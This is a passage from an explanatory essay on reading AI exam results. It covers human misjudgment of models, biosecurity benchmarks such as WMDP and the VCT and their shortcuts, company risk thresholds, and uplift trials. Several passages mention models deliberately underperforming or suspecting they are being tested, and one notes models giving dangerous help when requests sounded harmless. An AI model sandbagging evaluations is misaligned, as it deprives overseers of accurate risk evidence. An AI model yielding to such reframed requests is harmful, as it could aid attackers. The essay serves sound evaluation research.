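Someone who needs 50% confidence gives both kinds of answer equal weight. For someone who needs 99%, as with medical advice, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, which gave these results for three of their eight models:

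| Confidence required | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models in the 50% row and the worst in the 99% row. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people become overconfident in the most capable models, which does harm when mistakes are serious. The evidence for this is weak. Almost all the weight in the 99% row is on wrong answers, so the scores imply that people were about 62% confident in GPT-4 on questions it got wrong, and 61% confident in Alpaca, a far weaker model, on questions it got wrong. That is a one-point difference in a sample of 500 question pairs. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the credit GPT-4 should get for making fewer errors. It's safer to conclude that people were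 about equally poor at predicting the two models' errors.

Their mistakes were easy to understand, though. After seeing Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic. That would have been a sensible inference about a student, but Llama-2 got the arithmetic wrong.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and adults recruited online got 67%. The share of people who failed a problem was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

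They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. They paid for accurate predictions and didn't mention human performance to the people judging ChatGPT. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, predictions for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points and those for a person by nearly 7. On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, which was too low.

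Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one. Going from a problem that 7% of people fail to one that 87% fail would add, by the study's estimate,

0.164 × (87 − 7) ≈ 13 percentage points

to the increase. The bar exam is a hard test for people, so the same habit could make a pass sound like evidence of a great deal of untested ability.

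In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The human succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. Even with this feedback, 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". These percentages represent about 20 and 9 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

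ChatGPT's results in 2023 make people's assumption look worse than it would with later models, which partly share people's difficulties.

Other experiments support this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people expected GPT-4o's decisions to be more like human decisions than they were. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presentation matters too, since short videos were enough to change how people thought about language models.

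None of these experiments showed people a news story about an exam or asked what they concluded from one. A headline about the bar exam could plausibly make people trust a chatbot's legal advice more, but the experiments didn't test this, and their results don't show how many readers the three announcements misled.

### Underrating a system

The same habit can make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as unhelpful as advice on baby food, but the first is a mistake a person might make.

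The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents real errors, either strange ones or more human ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. Among those who saw the stranger errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, Dewey, instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors put people off a system that would probably have helped them.

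Critics of exam results have sometimes gone too far as well. Marshall went from a flawed test of one chatbot to the claim that "no app or algorithm will be able to do what a GP does", which no exam result could support. Coiera compared Babylon's study to testing a system on the data used to build it. Razzaki and colleagues, who ran the study, tested only conditions the system covered, but they kept their test cases separate from the ones used in development.

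When Aristo passed its science test, Davis told TechTalks that the result was largely a "Clever Hans phenomenon", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. Davis suggested some good, simple questions to check this. In one, a park had 500 squirrels in 1990 and 1,000 in 2019, and the program had to say whether the number had increased or decreased. But Davis also predicted that neural networks would struggle with such questions because they have "no inherent idea of magnitude or of time". Davis was treating the weaknesses of existing programs as a broader limit, as Arai did when explaining why the Todai Robot Project ended. Language models' later results in mathematics contradict Davis's prediction.

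A single set of results can support opposite headlines. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight language models with 42 students on essay questions from the Thai bar exam. It counts two of the models (25%) and 36% of the students as passing, and notes that the models could be described either as matching the median student or as passing less often than people do. The two passing models do not include GPT-5.4 Pro, which got 16 points, although the usual pass mark is 15. If that score counts as a pass, three of the eight models passed, or 37.5%, a slightly higher rate than the students'.

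## Exam-style tests of dangerous capabilities

Before releasing major models, AI companies test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are sets of exam questions. Companies hope their models score high on a bar exam, but they have reason to hope for low scores on these tests, because a high score may mean extra safeguards or a delayed release.

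Nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen and then check whether it spreads. Researchers can run laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, but a large enough trial costs millions of dollars, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. SecureBio, which writes many of the biology tests, estimates that a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model. A company can also give every model the same questions and compare the scores.

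A question that closely matches a step in making a weapon is a good test question, but publishing it could help someone make the weapon, a risk that bar exam questions don't carry. Test writers therefore either keep their questions private, which stops outsiders from checking them, or ask about something less dangerous and hope that a model's score also reflects the more dangerous knowledge.

### Three sets of questions

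The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of four-option questions. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help at each stage of a biological, chemical or computer attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know. They avoided the most dangerous details and asked instead about earlier steps, neighboring topics or single components.

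At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Two more experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question revealed anything sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000, or about $48 per question. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to check the public ones. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, which is fair evidence that a model that knows the published material also knows some of the more dangerous material. But a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, and both sets came from the same project in the same format, so a trick that works on one would probably work on the other. A second set of multiple-choice questions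 also can't establish the team's claim that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use".

WMDP also serves as a target for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The WMDP team's method lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Many of WMDP's questions are plain factual ones, which can serve this purpose.

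The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, covers practical work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. A typical question asks the candidate to interpret a problem with a laboratory procedure, often shown with an image. The writers chose problems whose answers people shouldn't be able to find online, and left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the candidate must select all the correct ones and no others.

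LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for scientists. Its more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions measure whether a model would make a useful research assistant, not whether it could help an attacker. Companies testing for biological risk use parts of it, such as the questions on DNA sequences, scientific figures and laboratory procedures. For the questions on procedures, the writers put errors into published instructions and asked candidates to find them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct instructions.

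### Shortcuts in WMDP

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They needed a reliable measure because they had removed material related to biological weapons from their models' training text and wanted to know whether this had kept the models from learning it.

They gave three other models an answer-only test, and the models chose the right answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right. If their successes had been independent of one another, the expected number would have been

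0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273 ≈ 179

so the models were probably relying on many of the same clues or the same knowledge. The training data of the most successful one ended, according to its developer, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

Some of the 405 questions do test knowledge. One asks what an enzyme does in a common virus. The correct option is the longest, but it's also the only one that describes the virus correctly, so a model that had learned basic virology could choose it without seeing the question.

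O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the set. For the first, they removed the 405 questions, which left 868. For the second, they went back to the full set and had the model rate the probability of each answer without seeing the others, then counted the most probable one as its choice. Here they left out 197 questions that make sense only when the candidate can compare the options, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076. Borchmann had criticized researchers for scoring questions of this kind one option at a time on the ARC science test.

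| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Options hidden (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Corrected for guessing, Llama's score falls from 63% on the full set to 53% on the 868 questions and 28% with the options hidden. Not all of that drop comes from shortcuts. Removing questions that three models find easy will lower the scores of similar models, as it did when the Allen Institute built ARC. Hiding the options also makes a test harder for a candidate who only partly knows the material.

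How effective the filtering looks depends on the version of the test. The most heavily filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set, so it appeared to still know a good deal about the subject. With the options hidden, it scored 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The shortcuts had made the model look more dangerous than it was and the filtering look less effective.

A low score on either version without web access may understate what a model could do with it, because a model can use facts it is given even if it didn't know them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each.

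### Comparing models with virologists

An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same questions under stated conditions. The VCT's baseline is better than most of the human comparisons for earlier exams. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary by the test's makers, explains that virologists answered questions in their own areas of expertise and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the whole test. On the questions in each virologist's specialty, o3 did better than 94% of them.

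An average of 22.1% sounds as if the virologists knew little about their own field, but the scoring is strict. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The share of questions with no mistakes would be

0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

On the same assumptions, o3 would have judged about 85% of the statements correctly, which is a clear lead but a less dramatic one than a score twice as high.

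The experts may also have disagreed with some of the official answers. Ho and Berg noted that the questions are specialized enough to approach the limits of what experts agree on. A high score on such questions partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the answers.

By April 2026, an early version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. It outscored every virologist tested, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio gave a margin of 0.3 points, which apparently reflects how much the score varied across repeated runs. If the 322 questions are a sample of the problems a virologist might face, the usual formula gives a margin of about 5 points.

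Published VCT scores don't all cover the same questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322, and reports results only for those without images, which excludes 172 of the 279 (62%). It warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test.

Davis's argument about what "any fool knows" also applies to the VCT. Its writers looked for problems that trained virologists find hard, so they had no reason to ask how to hold a pipette or keep a sample sterile. A virologist who can solve the hard problems can do these things too. A model may be able to explain them, but the test doesn't measure this, and it can't show whether a beginner could follow the explanation.

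### Epoch AI's critique and a defense

In 2025, Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing on whether they had run any.

Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, many of whose questions reminded them of a science quiz. But they doubted that any question set could show that a model would enable an amateur to make a weapon. Skeptics stress bottlenecks such as manual skill and access to a laboratory, and questions test neither. Ho and Berg thought the skeptics might be overstating both, since virologists don't treat manual skill as the main obstacle and many people already have access to laboratories.

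*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had similarly called for more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for realistic tests with proper controls.

Ho and Berg's second complaint was that companies explained too little about their other tests. In one of Anthropic's text-based trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. This would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the scale. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't given clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Outsiders often couldn't tell which score on these tests would have led a company to act, whereas the pass mark for a bar exam is known in advance.

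Anthropic also called the VCT saturated in its report on Claude Opus 4 because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, and they were right, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. The best score later rose to 52.0%, so the VCT could still measure progress.

SecureBio answers much the same criticism in an essay that doesn't mention Epoch AI. SecureBio has an interest in defending tests that it writes, but it concedes most of the objections, including that researchers poorly understand how scores relate to the potential for harm. It argues that laboratory trials, the only evidence some critics would accept, are too slow and expensive to run for every new model. It also argues that a model is less likely to pose a risk if it clearly lacks the relevant knowledge, even after a serious effort to elicit it. Ho and Berg largely agree that low scores are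 informative, and neither side claims that a high score proves a model is dangerous, so the two sides differ less than the criticism suggests.

SecureBio is more worried about scores that understate a model's ability. A determined user with time, tools and extra training data may get more out of a model than a standard test does. A company could suppress its model's score on a dangerous subject without removing the underlying ability. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. The builders of Aristo and Watson had no reason to want low scores, so checks designed for their kind of claim, such as looking for memorized answers, won't catch these problems.

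### How scores enter a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that tie safeguards to levels of capability. Ho and Berg found that the companies' levels are similar. All three have a level for models that could meaningfully help people with a moderate scientific background and few resources to cause serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher level, for models that could do the same for well-resourced experts.

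In 2025 all three companies had models near the lower level, and none treated a score as proof that a model had reached it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because rising scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google wrote that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the critical level within months.

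Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, even though they considered the tests weak evidence that the model could help amateurs make weapons. These positions are consistent, because a company can reasonably add protections when its tests leave it unsure whether a model is safe, even if the same scores would be a poor basis for announcing that the model can help an amateur.

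Evaluators now use other evidence alongside question sets. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week to test two early versions of GPT-5.5, with the filter that normally blocks dangerous biology requests turned off. SecureBio ran question sets as well as tasks in which the model worked as an agent, using software to design DNA or proteins or to program a laboratory robot. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking with the models.

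These conversations revealed things the VCT couldn't. One model version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew about. The models usually refused to give practical help with dangerous work, but sometimes became more willing when the request sounded harmless. SecureBio concluded that the help models could give expert planners remained a critical concern. Its experts based that judgment partly on the conversations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion.

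Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, the score would have understated the model's knowledge, but counting only the answered questions may overstate it, because they may have been easier. Models also sometimes give answers despite refusing. On one of the agent tasks, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts, but in most of those it still submitted something partly correct.

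### After saturation

By 2025, when *Deep Ignorance* and Epoch AI's critique appeared, WMDP and most of LAB-Bench no longer distinguished the leading models. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher calls many biology tests "pretty much saturated". The first response has been to write harder tests. *LABBench2* (2026) replaces many of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and requires models to find information or work with files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model. Like the experiments that removed the answer options from science questions, the drop suggests that the old format had made models look better prepared for research than they were.

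SecureBio has added three tests alongside the VCT. These are the scores of the GPT-5.5 version it tested:

| Test | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on selected high-concern pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% |

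GPT-5.5 had already outscored the human experts on all four tests, but there is still plenty of room for higher scores. The human baseline for World Class Bio is weak, though. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in the relevant field. Someone with an even chance of answering each question correctly would get both right a quarter of the time.

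Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June, still includes the VCT among its tests for the lower level, which the company now calls CB-1. But Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and concentrated on CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. In July, Anthropic based its safeguards for Claude Opus 5 partly on its judgment that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Comparing a model with an earlier one is useful, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over.

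Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion about CB-2 "with some uncertainty". To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the rare experts whose absence holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold in August, so "below CB-2" may mean slightly different things in different reports.

The CB-2 decision rests mostly on the findings of experts who worked with the model, and little on question sets, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment. The experts found the model's strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not reported any outside check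 of this conclusion.

The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, on designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (pieces of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. A model's failure under a tight budget is weak evidence that it can't do the task, since Todai's English team had turned 6 out of 15 into full marks with better preparation.

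Anthropic now releases each of these models in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Once a company assumes that a model has dangerous knowledge, a few more points on the VCT matter less than whether the safeguards work and whether the right people have access.

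Saturation can also leave a decision without usable evidence. In another of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, a version without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range associated with a higher level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated instead of human. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but in 2025 Anthropic had added protections to Opus 4 because it was unsure what the model could do.

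## What uplift trials add to exam scores

A model can score well on a virology exam and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much it helps by running uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The trials of medical advice in Kenyan clinics had much the same design. Biosecurity trials have to use a substitute task, because researchers can't let participants attempt the real one.

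The researchers assign people at random to two groups, so that the groups are likely to be similar in skill and motivation. One group gets the model. The control group gets ordinary internet access, because an attacker can already use search engines and YouTube, and the trial should measure only what the model adds. Both groups then attempt a safe stand-in, such as making a harmless virus or writing a plan that nobody carries out. Assessors who don't know which group a person was in measure the outcome against a standard fixed in advance. The result is often a ratio:

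uplift = success rate with the model / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference.

Such trials used to be rare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported one by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. In groups that small, one unusually able person can noticeably change the average.

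### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which beginners worked in a laboratory. One of the trial's senior authors explained the reason for it in a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

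For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before learning their group.

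The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy research. The only laboratory training they received was in safety. The staff who tested their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

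Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% with the models. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%), though it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

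Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

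### Novices at a computer

Scale AI and SecureBio found a much larger effect when novices did biology tasks on a computer. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used eight sets of questions and longer problems, including the VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks, and those in the AI group could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

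The trial was less strict than Active Site's. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with the models and tasks without them. This controls for differences between people, but it isn't random assignment, and ten is a small number. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. A few participants found published test questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices may have beaten them partly because they had more time. On the other hand, for one of the long tasks both groups received the research paper it was based on, which left the models less to add. None of this is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

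The more serious limitation is that the trial measured exam scores. A novice who copies a model's answers to the VCT will score as well as the model, so a large improvement is nearly guaranteed once the model is good at the exam. The improvement shows that beginners can get useful answers from a model and recognize enough of them to raise their scores, but not that they could use those answers in a laboratory.

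Even so, copying the model's answers would often have been the better strategy, because the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots had also found that people using a model did worse than the model alone. Safeguards were less of an obstacle, as 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, including information that could be misused.

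### Trials in the system cards

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with trained biologists. They had doctorates but no experience with biological weapons, and they had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a particular virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. These were the average numbers of failures for the groups with a model:

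| Group | People | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, though the control group had just six people. Anthropic had said it would consider an average of fewer than 1.8 failures notable. The biologists were still far from that level, and their best plan had two failures.

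The group with Opus 4.6, the newer of the two Opus models, made more critical mistakes than the group with the older model. This is weak evidence that Opus got worse, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

Mythos Preview also wrote five plans without a human partner, and these averaged 4.0 failures, close to the biologists' 4.3. So the biologists lost little of what the model could do and added little to it. Trained biologists may be better than novices at judging a model's answers, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

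More recent system cards describe exercises in which every participant had access to the model. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic formed five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, and asked them to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The two teams with experts in plant disease did slightly better than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This is limited evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, because there were only five teams.

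*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises in which people used Mythos 5.2, with 16 people in each. In one exercise, 13 people said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, and 14 said the same in the other. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

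These estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the model. A control group replaces such guesses with a measurement. People are not good at guessing how much a model helps. During Active Site's trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The Nigerian health workers also seem to have overrated the AI advice they received.

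There is less evidence outside biology. Anthropic's chemical weapons assessment of Mythos Preview relied on two experts who questioned the model, with no controlled trial.

### Why strong exam scores led to weak results

All the models with known VCT scores in these trials had beaten the expert average of 22.1%, but their users' results varied greatly with the task:

| Trial | Work | Result | VCT score of a model used |
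|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | 43.8% (o3) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 43.8% (o3) |
| Anthropic | Written plan | 4.3 critical failures with the model | 57.4% (Mythos Preview) |

The scores in the last column come from different versions of the test, so small differences between them mean little. When Anthropic updated its version in 2026, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

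The natural explanation for the laboratory result is a lack of hands-on skill. People can't learn from a written answer how to keep a sample sterile or see whether cells look healthy, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more than half of the control group managed to grow cells using only the internet, although experts had expected this to be especially difficult to learn without a teacher. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The cell results partly support them, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience was an obstacle for most people in that time.

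Wrong advice from the models was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before assembling them. This choice needs no manual skill, so a model should be able to help with it.

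Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Many of them had in fact requested several, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. These are the reanalyzed figures:

- 77 people had access to the models.
- 60 requested materials.
- 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt.
- 29 of those also used a suitable method.
- 12 succeeded.

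On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who made the right choice succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. The hands-on work was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad choices, often based on a model's bad advice, a larger one. The 41% may overstate how well the people who chose badly would have done with the right pieces, since those who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

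The models also lacked some of the knowledge this work required, which their high VCT scores did not reveal. If manual skill had been the only problem, those scores could have been an accurate measure of the models' practical knowledge.

Users may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on a photograph. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written requests, which beginners are likely to write. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more were more successful, but that is weak evidence because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

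Part of the apparent gap between the exam and the laboratory could be chance, because the trial had so few successes that two or three more in the model group would have reversed the main result. The models in the trial are also now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. How much more is unknown, because they compared the models' advice and did not repeat the laboratory work.

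Even a clear laboratory result would not measure the risk of an attack, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants practiced the steps separately instead of carrying out a whole project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of specialists and forecasters with strong records. Respondents thought a fivefold uplift in novices' success in a future repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

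### What a pass or a fail changes

It is often said that exams can rule danger out but not in. An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows what this claim depends on. Suppose that 20% of models give real uplift. A virology exam has a pass mark that 98% of the models with uplift reach, but so do 70% of the models without it. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
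| 200 models that give uplift | 196 | 4 |
| 800 models that don't | 560 | 240 |
| Chance that a model gives uplift | 196/756 ≈ 26% | 4/244 ≈ 1.6% |

If a given model has a 20% chance of giving uplift before the exam, a pass raises that chance only to about 26%, because so many harmless models also pass. A fail lowers it to under 2%.

Now suppose that 30% of the models with uplift fail, because the testers didn't get them to show their full ability or because the models deliberately performed badly. Of the 200 models with uplift, 60 would fail, along with the same 240 harmless ones:

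60 / (60 + 240) = 20%

Because 70% of models of each kind now pass the exam, neither a pass nor a fail changes the chance that a model is one kind rather than the other.

An exam can therefore rule out danger only if nearly every dangerous model would pass it, and testers have to show this for each new model. The Todai Robot Project's leader took its programs' failures in 2016 as evidence of what AI could not do, but within three years a language model had shown much of that conclusion to be wrong. Anthropic removes safeguards from the versions it tests, but in September it reported that even such a version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Models now also often suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August risk report that this may be more common than it believes.

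The other half of the claim, that exams can't show that a model is dangerous, depends on how many harmless models pass. If only 10% of them did, a pass would raise the chance of uplift from 20% to 71%. A harder exam could therefore be much better evidence, provided it is hard in the ways that matter to an attacker. Anthropic's mark for a notable VCT result, the expert average, no longer distinguishes one leading model from another, because Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that average and later models have scored higher still.

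A large enough trial can add to what the exam showed. In the first version of the example, a model that has passed the exam has a 26% chance of giving uplift. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it has only a 36% chance of detecting real uplift, as Active Site's had for a doubling of the odds, a negative result lowers the chance of uplift from 26% to about 19%. If it has a 90% chance of detecting real uplift, a negative result lowers the chance of uplift to about 4%, and a positive result raises it to about 86%.

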